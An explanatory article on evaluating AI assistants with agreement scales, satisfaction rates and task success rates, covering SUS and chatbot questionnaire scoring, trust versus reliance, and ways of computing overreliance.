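# Measuring trust and usability of AI assistants with agreement scales, satisfaction rates and task success rates

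## What is measured and the three instruments

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions or carries out tasks on request, usually in ordinary written or spoken language. Before a company releases one or a hospital buys one, a group of people will normally try it. Most testers then judge the assistant by some mix of three measures: how far users agree with statements about it, what share of users say they are satisfied, and how many of the attempted tasks were completed correctly. All three methods are older than today's assistants and come from research on how people use computers, where the quality being measured was called usability.

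### Usability and trust

The standard definition of usability comes from ISO 9241-11, Part 11 of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines usability as the extent to which specified users can use a system, product or service "to achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of ...". The first edition (ISO, 1998) dealt with visual display terminals. The second edition (2018) extends to services and systems of all kinds, and ISO confirmed it as current in 2023.

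The repeated word "specified" matters because ISO treats usability as an outcome of use and explicitly states that it is not an attribute of a product. An assistant that works well for accountants at the end of the month may work badly for their clients, so results from testing only accountants apply only to accountants. Under this definition, a claim that an assistant "is usable" is incomplete without details of who used it and for what.

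Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users reach their goals, and the task success rate measures it. Satisfaction is the extent to which people's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations. Satisfaction rates and agreement scales both measure it. None of the three instruments directly measures efficiency, which is the resources people use in relation to the results they get. To measure efficiency, testers need to record time or costs, including the time a person spends checking an AI assistant's output. Many testers only ask whether the assistant was quick or easy to use, which measures people's opinions about efficiency.

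Evaluators have often measured only some parts of usability. In *Current practice in measuring usability* (2006), Hornbæk sorted the measures used in 180 studies of user interfaces, published between 1999 and 2002, into ISO's three parts. He found that 62% of the studies measured satisfaction in some form and 57% measured how long tasks took, while 22% neither measured effectiveness (whether people got the work right) nor controlled for it.

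Evaluators of AI added trust to the three parts. ISO does not name it, even among further outcomes of use such as accessibility and avoidance of harm. Evaluators added it because an assistant can be easy to use and fluent but still wrong. A user who cannot find the print button knows that something has failed, but a user who receives a well-written summary of a paper may have no sign that the assistant misread it.

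In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied their system CoSLR, which helps researchers produce systematic literature reviews, surveys of all the evidence on a question that follow a documented method. They point out that language models now write review text so fluent and full of citations that readers can hardly tell whether it has been verified. Sixty-three people used CoSLR for about fifteen minutes each and rated its usability 3.78 out of 5 on average. They rated their trust in its summaries without further checking 3.02 on average, and 35% of them chose 4 or 5.

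The researchers did not assess how accurate the summaries were, so the study cannot show whether a trust score of 3.02 is too low or too high. Higher satisfaction and task success are nearly always better, but more trust is better only when the system is reliable enough to justify it. Evaluators would like trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right.

Tests cover a limited set of tasks with known answers, so testers cannot check every answer an assistant will give. After the test, users must decide for themselves each time whether to check an answer. Testers ask about trust to try to learn something about that later decision.

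### The three instruments

The first of the three numbers comes from agreement items. An agreement item is a single statement, such as "This interface was easy to use", which a person rates from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An agreement scale is a set of such items that the tester adds or averages into one score. Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot*, gave five experts a sixteen-item scale for the usability of chatbots and an eight-item scale for trust. The assistant they were testing draws diagrams of business processes from written descriptions. It scored 67.2 out of 100 for usability and 48.8 for trust. (The arithmetic behind such scores needs a section to itself.)

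A satisfaction rate is the share of respondents whose answer counts as "satisfied". In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), thirteen scientists who had worked with an AI assistant on a climate assessment chose among five answers. One was very satisfied, six were somewhat satisfied, three were neutral, two were somewhat dissatisfied and one was very dissatisfied. If both kinds of "satisfied" count, the rate is seven out of thirteen, or 54%.

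A task success rate is the share of attempted tasks that meet a criterion for success fixed in advance. *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI* (2026) uses an unusually clear criterion. An AI agent guided twenty people through a branching repair task, and an attempt succeeded if the repair sequence ran to its end and a status lamp confirmed it. Nineteen people succeeded, a rate of 95%. Participants rated the agent's trustworthiness and competence at 4.87 out of 7, which is above the midpoint but much less positive than the success rate. Few tasks that people bring to an assistant have such a clear sign of success, and for essays, advice or analysis somebody has to judge the result.

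### Opinions, actions and results

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the observable behaviour of following or using what a system offers. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers in which people made decisions with help from AI. Some researchers had measured trust by asking people about it. Others had measured it by counting how often people accepted the AI's suggestion, or switched to it after first giving a different answer. Lai and colleagues object that these counts measure reliance, which also depends on workload, time pressure, perceived risk and people's confidence in themselves. A clerk may accept a suggestion she does not trust because she is short of time, and a doctor may check a suggestion he trusts because he is careful.

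Islam and colleagues do not treat their trust ratings as evidence that anyone would skip verification, because the ratings reflect "a self-reported attitude rather than observed behaviour". To measure overreliance (following the system when it is wrong) or underreliance (rejecting it when it is right), evaluators need to observe what people do on tasks with known answers.

People can report on their actions and results as well as their feelings, so the distinction between self-report and observation is separate from the one between attitude and behaviour. One question in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reads "How successful do you feel you were in completing the task?" The answer is a self-report about a result, and the person may be mistaken. ISO's definitions also allow for users being unaware that they have made an error in using a system.

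Studies report ratings as measured performance often enough that readers should look for it. Hornbæk gives the example of a study of a customizable version of Microsoft Word. Participants rated their ability to learn the program's features, and the abstract then reported that people "were better able to learn" with the new design. In a more recent study, Lauer and colleagues report usability, trust and a "task quality" score of 54.4%. That score is the average of five experts' ratings on eight questions, such as whether the diagrams showed the key activities in the right order. The experts' opinions are useful, but the score could be mistaken for a success rate, and nobody counted how many diagrams were correct.

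Self-report is still the obvious way to find out whether people liked using an assistant. The alternatives that Hornbæk found in the literature, such as heart-rate measurements, are indirect and rare. Self-report becomes a problem when an answer about a feeling replaces a fact that somebody could have checked.

A rating of the system must also be kept separate from the results of the people using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the correct answers beforehand. Three language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

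Part of the loss came from people leaving out symptoms, and part came from people not including a relevant condition in their final answer after a model had mentioned it. The models date from 2024 and newer ones have more medical knowledge, so the percentages may well have changed. But the gap shows why a score for the assistant alone cannot replace the success rate of its users, which is what ISO means by effectiveness.

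### Five terms for judging a measure

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. If a user rates an assistant 4 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday without using it in between, the rating is unreliable. For agreement scales, researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of a narrower kind of reliability, which rises towards 1 as people's answers to different items become more strongly correlated. The trust and competence scale in the robot repair study reached 0.93, which is high. Cronbach's alpha can't be calculated for a single question, like the one on trust in CoSLR.

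*Validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Kitchen scales that always show 100 grams too much are reliable but not valid. Lai and colleagues recommend asking both whether a test measures the intended concept (construct validity) and whether it covers the whole of it (content validity). The satisfaction question that the thirteen scientists answered is labelled "AI Assistant Usability" in the results table. It may measure satisfaction well, but satisfaction is only one of the three parts of usability. Checks of validity or reliability used to be rare. Of the 112 studies in Hornbæk's review that measured satisfaction, ten reported any work on either.

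*Correlation* describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, on a range from -1 to 1, where 0 means no such tendency. Among CoSLR users, trust in unchecked output and expected time savings had a correlation of 0.30. People who trusted the output more tended to expect larger savings, but there were many exceptions. This correlation does not show that either caused the other, and Islam and colleagues suggest that a general fondness for AI may explain both.

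A *confidence interval* is a range computed from a sample by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. In the medical study, the interval for the average number of relevant conditions named per case was 0.42 to 0.54 for people using the model GPT-4o and 0.55 to 0.67 for people without a model. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Confidence intervals account for chance in who was sampled, but not for errors such as a badly worded question or a wrong answer key.

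A *control group* does the same tasks without the thing being tested. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of the three models or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. Across all the groups, about 43% of answers on what to do were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing at random among the five options. The control group did just as well as the people using the models at choosing what to do, and better at naming conditions. Without a control group, a tester might have credited the models with the improvement over guessing.

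### Why testers use the instruments together

These instruments are used partly because they take little effort. Recruiting people and randomly assigning them to groups takes money and planning, whereas a questionnaire at the end of a session takes minutes. If the participants are already doing tasks, counting their successes adds little work.

Each instrument also seems to detect problems that the others miss. A success rate can reveal errors that users never noticed, and a satisfaction rate can reveal that users hated how an assistant got them to the right answer. There is some evidence that the instruments' results differ in practice. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whose assistant asked clarifying questions were more satisfied than people whose assistant did not (5.3 against 4.9 on average), but the researchers found no statistically significant difference on three questions about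 trust. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) separates satisfaction from perceived accuracy, since people may prefer a definite answer to a refusal even when they recognise that the answer could be wrong. Satisfaction ratings can also miss task failure. In *GAUGE* (2026), 57.5% of the conversations that a human panel rated satisfactory had failed at the task.

The value of combining instruments depends on which ones are combined. *VIGIL* (2026), an evaluation of an AI system for company IT support, reports results from 23 users on four questionnaires covering usability, workload, trust and acceptance of the technology. Trust scored 4.29 out of 5 and acceptance 4.41. But the same people filled in all four questionnaires after the same pilot, and a user who simply enjoyed taking part could have answered all of them more favorably. Four good results gathered this way are weaker evidence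 than they appear, and weaker than two results would be if one came from checking the work.

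## Agreement scales and how answers become a usability score

To get a usability score such as 4.29 out of 5 from a questionnaire, researchers have to choose the statements people respond to, assign a number to each answer, combine the numbers and find something to compare the score with. Each of these choices can change the result, sometimes by more than the difference the study reports.

### Items and scales

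The method goes back to the American social psychologist Rensis Likert, who published *A Technique for the Measurement of Attitudes* in 1932. Likert distinguished the row of possible answers under a statement from the scale itself. The scale exists only once a researcher has combined people's answers to a set of statements, usually eight or more. His answers ran from strong disapproval to strong approval, and later researchers changed them to disagreement and agreement. Many papers now call a single question with five boxes "a Likert scale", so readers have to check how many statements a score is based on.

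The number of items matters because any single answer is partly accidental. One person may take "easy to use" to mean easy to learn, and another may tick the wrong box. Adding up ten or sixteen answers partly cancels out these errors and keeps what the answers have in common. This works only if the items measure something in common, so choosing the statements takes some care.

*SUS* (Brooke, 1995) describes how Brooke chose the statements for the System Usability Scale (SUS), which became the most widely used questionnaire of its kind. He developed it in the 1980s at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, to test office software on customers. It had to be short because customers were unlikely to finish a long questionnaire after up to an hour of often frustrating exercises. Brooke collected 50 candidate statements and picked two programs, one that colleagues agreed was really easy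 to use and one that was almost impossible to use, even for experts. Twenty people from his group, from secretaries to systems programmers, rated both programs on all 50 statements. He kept ten that drew the most extreme answers and correlated closely with one another (absolute correlations of 0.7 to 0.9). The ten statements alternate between praising and criticising the system.

### Scoring the System Usability Scale

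Each SUS item has answers numbered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered items are favourable to the system, and each contributes the answer minus 1. The even-numbered items are unfavourable, and each contributes 5 minus the answer. Every item therefore adds between 0 and 4 points, and 4 is always the best result for the system. The ten contributions add up to at most 40, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches the range to 100:

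SUS = 2.5 × [(sum of odd answers − 5) + (25 − sum of even answers)]

Here is one invented respondent, with the statements shortened:

| Item | Statement | Answer | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would like to use it often | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Needlessly complex | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Would need technical support | 1 | 5 − 1 | 4 |
| 5 | Functions well integrated | 3 | 3 − 1 | 2 |
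| 6 | Too inconsistent | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 7 | Most people would learn it fast | 5 | 5 − 1 | 4 |
| 8 | Cumbersome | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 9 | Felt confident using it | 3 | 3 − 1 | 2 |
| 10 | Had a lot to learn first | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |

The points add up to 30, so this respondent's score is 30 × 2.5 = 75. The tester averages all respondents' scores to get the system's score.

A score of 75 means 75% of the available points. It does not measure the share of users who were satisfied or the share of tasks that went well. A person who answers "neutral" to every item scores 50. A person who strongly agrees with every item also scores 50, because the five favourable items earn 4 points each and the five unfavourable ones earn none. Lewis and Sauro, in *Should You Use the Mean or Median of the SUS?*, found a spike at exactly 50 among 18,853 individual scores, and they advise researchers to look more closely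 at respondents with that score.

The multiplication by 2.5 has no scientific purpose. In *SUS: A Retrospective* (2013), Brooke calls it a marketing strategy, because managers and engineers understood a range of 0 to 100 more easily than one of 10 to 50, and improvements looked bigger on the wider range. The drawback he names is that people mistake scores for percentages.

A score is interpreted by comparing it with other scores. The usual benchmark is 68, which is an average, not a pass mark. *SUStisfied?* (Sauro, 2011) reports this average from almost 500 studies with more than 5,000 users of business and consumer software, websites and mobile phones. In Sauro's collection, a score of 70 is higher than those of about 56% of products, a score above 79 is in the top 15%, and a score below 51 is in the bottom 15%. A product whose users were neutral about everything would score 50 and so fall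 in the bottom 15%, because most people rate most products favourably.

### Why chatbots got a scale of their own

The products in Sauro's 2011 collection had screens with menus and buttons. Holmes, Moorhead and colleagues, in *Usability testing of a healthcare chatbot* (2019), argue that chatbots differ from such products in ways that matter for testing. Users find a chatbot's functions by talking to it, and a misunderstood question hurts a chatbot the way a bad search page hurts a website. The team tested WeightMentor, a chatbot that helps people keep weight off, on thirty healthy adults. Its average SUS score was 84.8, in the top few per cent of products. But the benchmark data included no chatbots, so we can't tell from the score whether WeightMentor was good for a chatbot or whether chatbots in general score high.

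For the same test, the team wrote the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (CUQ). It has sixteen items, again half favourable and half unfavourable, on topics such as whether the chatbot explained its purpose, understood what the user typed and coped with mistakes. WeightMentor averaged 76.2 on it. Holmes and colleagues found that SUS and a third questionnaire together accounted for about 80% of the variation in people's CUQ scores, and they suggest that the remaining 20% reflects qualities specific to chatbots. Some of it may, but random error in people's answers would also leave some variation unexplained.

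The scoring guide in Ulster University's *Chatbot Usability Questionnaire* follows the logic of SUS. If P is the sum of a person's answers to the eight favourable items and N is the sum for the eight unfavourable ones, then

CUQ = 100 × [(P − 8) + (40 − N)] / 64

The divisor is 64 because sixteen items can each earn 4 points.

The Ulster team tested the questionnaire itself in *Towards validating a chatbot usability scale* (2023). Twenty-six people used and rated three chatbots the researchers had picked as good, average and poor, then repeated this about two weeks later. The scores distinguished the three chatbots, and scores from the two rounds correlated at above 0.7. This is useful evidence of validity and reliability, though it comes from few people and only one chatbot at each level of quality.

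The items are also dated. One measures whether the chatbot failed to recognise a lot of the user's inputs, a fault that was common in 2019 but is much rarer in assistants built on large language models. None of the sixteen measures whether the answers were true, so a friendly assistant that gave relevant but false answers could score very well.

### The five-expert study

Lauer and colleagues used the CUQ to evaluate KICoPro, their assistant that draws diagrams in a standard notation called BPMN and accepts requests to change them. The five testers worked for the same organisation and had all used chatbots before. The paper describes them as experts who work extensively with such diagrams, though two reported doing so less than one day a week.

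The study began with an hour-long remote introduction, in which the testers stated their expectations. They then had two weeks to try KICoPro on two supplied process descriptions and any others they liked. After a group discussion of about three and a half hours, they spent half an hour filling in the questionnaires. Brooke recommends giving the SUS questionnaire before any discussion. Lauer's five testers had heard each other's complaints before they rated KICoPro, so their answers were not independent.

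| Measure | Items | Mean score | Lowest and highest person | Comparison figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (CUQ) | 16 | 67.2 | 56.3 and 73.4 | 68 |
| Trust | 8 | 48.8% | 31.3% and 59.4% | 60% |
| Task quality | 8 | 54.4% | 25.0% and 65.6% | none |

The paper gives the average answer to each item, so readers can check the usability score. The averages sum to 28 for the favourable items and 17 for the unfavourable ones. The score is therefore (28 − 8) + (40 − 17) = 43 out of a possible 64, or 67.2 out of 100.

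Lauer and colleagues describe this as marginally below the benchmark of 68 for chatbot usability. Five people gave eighty answers, and if three of those answers had been one step more favourable, the mean would have passed 68. The benchmark is also doubtful. Lauer and colleagues credit it to the work validating the CUQ, but Ulster University's page about the CUQ gives 68 as the benchmark for SUS. The two questionnaires can give different scores for the same product. The thirty people who tried WeightMentor scored it more than eight points lower on the CUQ than on SUS.

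The trust score comes from eight items that the team adapted from an existing trust questionnaire. Their averages sum to 23.6, and (23.6 − 8)/32 gives 48.75%. This means that the average answer was 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below neutral, not that the testers trusted KICoPro 48.75% of the time or that about half of them trusted it. The paper compares the score with a "suggested" threshold of 60% for acceptable trust but cites no source for it. The comparison also depends on how the total is converted to a percentage. Some researchers divide the total by the highest possible total, and 23.6 out of 40 is 59%, just below the threshold.

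The single items are more informative than the total score of 48.8%, which combines unanimous disagreement about correctness with mild approval of other things. The item about being able to rely on KICoPro to be correct had the lowest average, 1.8. Given the small spread among five people, four must have disagreed and one strongly disagreed. The same people leaned towards agreeing that KICoPro would do better than an inexperienced human (3.8), and they weren't suspicious of it.

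The testers explained the complaint in the discussion. They found the interface simple but did not know how to word a request so that it worked. Long descriptions produced diagrams that covered only part of the process. Entering a description piece by piece helped but took extra mental work. Requests for one change sometimes altered other parts of the diagram, and some diagrams broke the rules of the notation. KICoPro never asked a question when a description was ambiguous. The testers also found it slow, and one said that it slowed experts down on complex processes.

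They still saw uses for such a tool, including first drafts for people who do not normally draw these diagrams, checks on existing diagrams, and turning photographs of hand-drawn sketches into finished diagrams. But they warned that beginners would need better output than experts do, because beginners cannot spot the errors. The usability score of 67.2 doesn't reflect any of this, and a team trying to improve KICoPro would learn far more from the discussion.

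### Agreeing with everything

Some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which psychologists call acquiescence. This makes it different from wanting to please the tester or having made up one's mind beforehand.

If a questionnaire has only favourable statements, acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, can be mistaken for enthusiasm. Reverse-worded items help to correct for this. Suppose a person's answers on a ten-item scale are all one step too far towards "agree". If every item is favourable, the score rises by 10 points out of 40, or 25 on the 0–100 range. If half the items are unfavourable, five item scores rise by one and five fall by one, so the total doesn't change. Brooke also hoped that alternating favourable and unfavourable items would make people stop and read each statement.

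The cancellation protects the average, but if a person agrees both that the assistant is easy to use and that it is needlessly complex, the tester still doesn't know what that person thinks. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, add that such answers need not come from acquiescence. The person may have skimmed the second statement or been confused by it.

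The study examined the answers of 700 patients with inflammatory bowel disease to a twenty-item questionnaire about fatigue, in which half the items ask about fitness instead. If reversing the wording of items worked, two items with nearly the same content and opposite wording ("I feel tired", "I am rested") should agree better than two items with somewhat different content and the same wording. They did not agree better, since on average about 5.4% of patients gave sharply conflicting answers to the first kind of pair and about 5.0% to the second. The difference is too small to show that reversal did much harm, but it had no visible benefit either.

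Sauro and Lewis (2011) tested whether the wording of a usability questionnaire affects response bias by rewriting SUS so that all ten statements were favourable. For instance, "I found the system very cumbersome to use" became a statement that the website was very intuitive. In two experiments with 161 and 213 people on eleven websites, they found no evidence that the two versions differed in response bias. In its own account of the work, the research firm MeasuringU reports that average scores and the number of "agree" answers were statistically indistinguishable between the two versions in the larger experiment.

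However, Sauro and Lewis found that 21 of 158 questionnaires (13%) contained user errors, such as agreeing with a criticism when the user meant to disagree. Researchers had also miscoded 3 of 27 datasets (11%), typically by forgetting to reverse the scores for unfavourable items. This error is hard to notice because the result still looks like a usability score. If Lauer and colleagues had made it, KICoPro would have scored 45.3 instead of 67.2.

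The items in the KICoPro evaluation were scored correctly, but one result seems to have been misinterpreted. The statement that KICoPro was unable to handle errors received an average of 1.8, meaning that most testers disagreed with it. This is a favorable result, yet the results table marks the item as negative and critical.

Reverse wording can also mislead researchers about what a scale measures. In 2011 Sauro reported that items 4 and 10 of SUS form a separate measure of how easy a system is to learn. *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale* reports that later analyses did not consistently find this. Instead, the favourable items tended to form one group and the unfavourable items another, which the wording alone can cause. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (2025), a guide to building questionnaires, gives the same warning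 and recommends using reversed items sparingly.

The evidence favours wording all new usability questionnaire items in the same direction. But it comes mostly from studies of websites with unsupervised American participants, and acquiescence may be stronger elsewhere. The original SUS has decades of comparison data, so there is little reason to abandon it as long as somebody checks the scoring. Brooke says he might do things differently if he were starting again.

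### Averaging ordered answers

All these scoring rules treat the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" as equal to the step from "neutral" to "agree", but the answers show only an order. Statisticians call data *ordinal* when only the order has meaning, and *interval* when equal differences between the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether it is valid to average ordinal answers.

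Two groups of ten people rate the statement "I would use this assistant again" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Everyone in the first group answers "neutral", while half of the second group strongly disagrees and half strongly agrees. Both groups average 3, but a company would want to treat them very differently, since the second is split between people who are keen on the assistant and people who don't want to use it again.

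An average hides how widely answers are spread, even for measurements such as temperature. A group split evenly between "strongly disagree" (1) and "strongly agree" (5) averages 3, the same as a group that is all neutral. With ordinal data, the comparison also depends on which numbers we assign to the answers. If "strongly agree" is further from neutral and should count as 7, the divided group averages 4 and scores higher than the neutral one. If "strongly disagree" is further from neutral and should count as −1, the divided group averages 2 and scores lower. We can't tell from the answers which numbering is right.

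Norman defends averaging answers to agreement scales in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics* (2010), citing studies going back to the 1930s in which the usual tests for comparing averages gave sound answers even though the data broke their assumptions. Defenders also argue that a sum of many items behaves much more like interval data than a single item does. Lewis and Sauro point out that the median of a single five-point item can only be a whole or half number, however many people answer, so it misses differences that the mean picks up. Across 210 products, median SUS scores ran about two points higher than means. Since the benchmarks are means, comparing a median with the benchmark of 68 makes a product look slightly better than it is.

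Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), show that treating agreement ratings as ordinary numbers can find differences that don't exist, miss real ones and even put two groups in the wrong order. They also show that averaging several items doesn't fix these errors. Their alternative, the ordered-probit model, assumes that each person's opinion lies on a continuous line, which cut-off points divide into the five answers. The model estimates the cut-offs from the data instead of assuming that they are evenly spaced.

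The errors are easiest to see when opinions differ in spread. Two groups might both have an average opinion of exactly "agree", but with a standard deviation of half a step in the first group and two steps in the second. If opinions follow a bell curve and the cut-offs between answers are evenly spaced, the first group's answers average 4.0 and the second's 3.7. The second average is lower because that group's enthusiasts can't tick anything higher than 5, while its critics have plenty of room below. An analyst comparing these averages would report a difference in average opinion where there is none.

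So the dispute changes conclusions mainly when a difference is small, when one group is much more divided than the other, or when answers cluster near the top of the range. The last condition is common in studies of AI assistants, where averages above 4 out of 5 are not unusual. If one assistant has at least as many people as the other at "strongly agree", at least as many at "agree" or higher, and so on down the range, its average can't be lower under any numbering that keeps the answers in order, so the dispute doesn't affect which assistant comes out ahead.

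Readers can check this only if a paper prints how many people gave each answer, and many don't. Lauer's five testers rated the statement that KICoPro understood them well at 3.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.30. The answers 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 produce those figures, and so do 1, 3, 4, 4 and 4. In the first case, two testers felt understood and two did not, while in the second, three felt understood and one strongly disagreed. Printing all five answers would have taken no more room than printing the average and standard deviation.

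### Validated scales and home-made items

Lauer's study used task-quality items written for it. Neither SUS nor the CUQ has an item as specific as whether KICoPro carried out a requested change, which a team building diagram software needs to know. The score of 54.4% lacks context because no other product has a score on the same items. The paper also reports no check of whether the items measure one thing or whether people would answer the same way a week later. The printed averages for the eight items give 56.9%, not 54.4%, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

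A validated scale comes with some of those checks already done, but scales described as validated vary widely in how much evidence supports them. Brooke called SUS robust and reliable, but the HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), a checklist review of his original paper, finds that the paper reports no reliability coefficient, validity test or analysis of the scale's structure. Other researchers supplied these later, and Sauro cites a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92 from the most thorough examination. The evidence for the CUQ comes from twenty-six people and three chatbots.

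Sauro reports that people who had looked at a website for five seconds gave it SUS scores statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had spent ten minutes doing tasks on it. He concludes that users recognise good usability very quickly, but the result could equally mean that SUS scores depend heavily on first impressions. That would be a problem when rating AI assistants, because five seconds is too short to find out whether an assistant's answers are any good.

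Validation is also specific to a particular set of items. According to Brooke, testers can safely change "system" to "website", or use "awkward" instead of "cumbersome", which some non-native speakers of English did not understand. Adding or dropping items, however, changes the scale's validity. The same caution applies to the trust items that Lauer's team adapted from a validated questionnaire.

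Testers need to use the same standard items each time to compare a new version of an assistant with the old one, or with a competitor built on a different technology. If they want to know what to fix, they also need specific questions, and can add a few after the standard ones as long as they keep the scores separate.

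## Trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour

A trust score like KICoPro's 48.8% measures how five people felt about an assistant after using it for two weeks. It doesn't measure whether they would send the assistant's next diagram to a client unchecked. Researchers call the feeling "trust" and the act of using the assistant's work "reliance", and they need a third term for the qualities of an assistant that would justify either.

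### Definitions

Most researchers who study trust in AI borrow their definition from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work on automation, which defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, adopt this definition partly because it emphasises risk. Trust is relevant when someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, but hardly relevant when they ask for a limerick, because they lose nothing if the limerick is bad.

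Lee and See built on work by Mayer and colleagues (1995) about trust between people. Mayer's team separated trust, which is an attitude of the person who trusts, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the other party and depends on ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See adapted these three qualities to machines as performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). A machine can do well on one and badly on another. A shopping assistant, for example, may have details of every phone plan on the market and still list the sponsors' plans first. A user who answers a single question about trust in that assistant has to weigh its performance against its purpose, and the tester can't tell from the answer how the user did so.

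If trust runs ahead of an assistant's trustworthiness, people tend to overrely on it, and if trust lags behind, they tend to underrely.

Calibration is hard to measure directly because a trust rating and an accuracy rate have no common unit. Nobody can say whether 5 out of 7 is the right amount of trust in an assistant that is right 71% of the time. Researchers therefore check calibration indirectly, by testing whether trust is higher for a better assistant than for a worse one, or whether people follow the assistant more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

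### Two awkward cases

A translator with forty pages due in the morning uses an AI assistant because she can't finish without it, even though she believes it mistranslates legal terms. Her trust is low but her reliance is high, so anyone who inferred her trust from a log of her actions would wrongly conclude that she trusts the assistant. Her low trust still affects how she uses it. If she accepts the ordinary sentences unchecked and checks every legal term, she is relying on the assistant about as well as anyone could.

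Suppose a retired accountant is sure an assistant would get her tax return right, but does it herself because she enjoys it. Money is at stake, so the definition of trust applies, and her trust is high even though her reliance is zero. It would be odd to call this underreliance, because she wants to enjoy the work as well as get the return right, and the assistant can help only with getting it right.

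Trust seems to be always trust to do something in particular, and people have reasons besides trust for asking or not asking an assistant. If the accountant didn't count as trusting the assistant because it can't help her do what she wants to do, her trust would depend on whether she felt like doing sums that evening, even though her opinion of the assistant hadn't changed. Testers therefore have to ask users what they think of an assistant and observe what they do with it.

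### Computing overreliance and underreliance

Watching people use an assistant is informative only if the tester knows which answers are right and what each person would have done alone. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had both pieces of information. Their participants solved thirty problems in a row. For each problem, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, chose a final answer, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms.

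Srinivasan and Thomason count only the problems on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. If the two agreed from the start, the final answer reveals nothing about reliance, because the person would probably have given it anyway. The remaining cases fall into four cells. Here is an invented example with 100 disagreements:

| | Person switched to the AI's answer | Person did not switch |
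|---|---|---|
| AI right | 42 | 18 |
| AI wrong | 14 | 26 |

Overreliance = switches when the AI was wrong / all cases where it was wrong = 14 / 40 = 35%

Underreliance = refusals when the AI was right / all cases where it was right = 18 / 60 = 30%

Switch rate = all switches / all disagreements = 56 / 100 = 56%

The switch rate alone can't distinguish good judgement from bad. Suppose another group also switches 56 times, but 36 times when the AI is right and 20 times when it is wrong. Its overreliance is 50% and its underreliance is 40%. If each problem has only two options, the first group gets 68 answers right and the second gets 56.

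Srinivasan and Thomason also add the two error rates together and call the sum total inappropriate reliance. The two rates have different denominators, so the sum is not a percentage of cases and can go up to 200%. It is 100% for anyone who is equally likely to switch whether the AI is right or wrong, including someone who always or never switches. For example, a person who switches 70% of the time in both cases has an overreliance of 70% and an underreliance of 30%. Only a sum below 100% shows that people can tell good advice from bad, and in the earlier example it is 65%.

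The AI is also least accurate when it disagrees with the person. In the science task, the AI was right 71% of the time and people working alone were right 67% of the time. A random draw decided whether the AI was right on each question, so its errors were independent of theirs. When a person and the AI disagreed, the AI was therefore right only about 55% of the time. An assistant that is right on seven questions in ten can be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong when someone has to choose between its answer and their own.

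### The twelve-item trust scale

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the questionnaire that AI researchers now use most often to measure trust. The systems in question were then more often industrial and military machines than chatbots. People rate its twelve items from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five items are unfavourable and cover deception, underhanded behaviour, harm, and the user's suspicion and wariness. The other seven cover confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust itself and familiarity. Ratings of trust and distrust correlated at about -0.95 in the original work, so Jian's team concluded that they were opposite ends of a single scale. If so, a researcher can reverse the unfavourable ratings and average all twelve.

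Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on AI with 1,485 adults in the United States, changing only the word "system" to "AI". Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI did well in one video and failed in the other. In the successful versions, the chatbot answered simple questions correctly and the car drove safely through a city. In the failed versions, the chatbot stated that the sky is brown and the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

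Scores differed sharply between the good and bad chatbots. The trust items averaged 4.57 for the good one and 2.00 for the bad one, and the distrust items averaged 2.31 and 4.81. But the answers did not fit a single dimension running from distrust to trust. Scharowski and colleagues used factor analysis, which tests how many underlying attitudes could explain the correlations among the items. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted much better than a model with one factor. The correlation between the two scores was -0.70, much weaker than -0.95. They recommend reporting both scores and never combining them.

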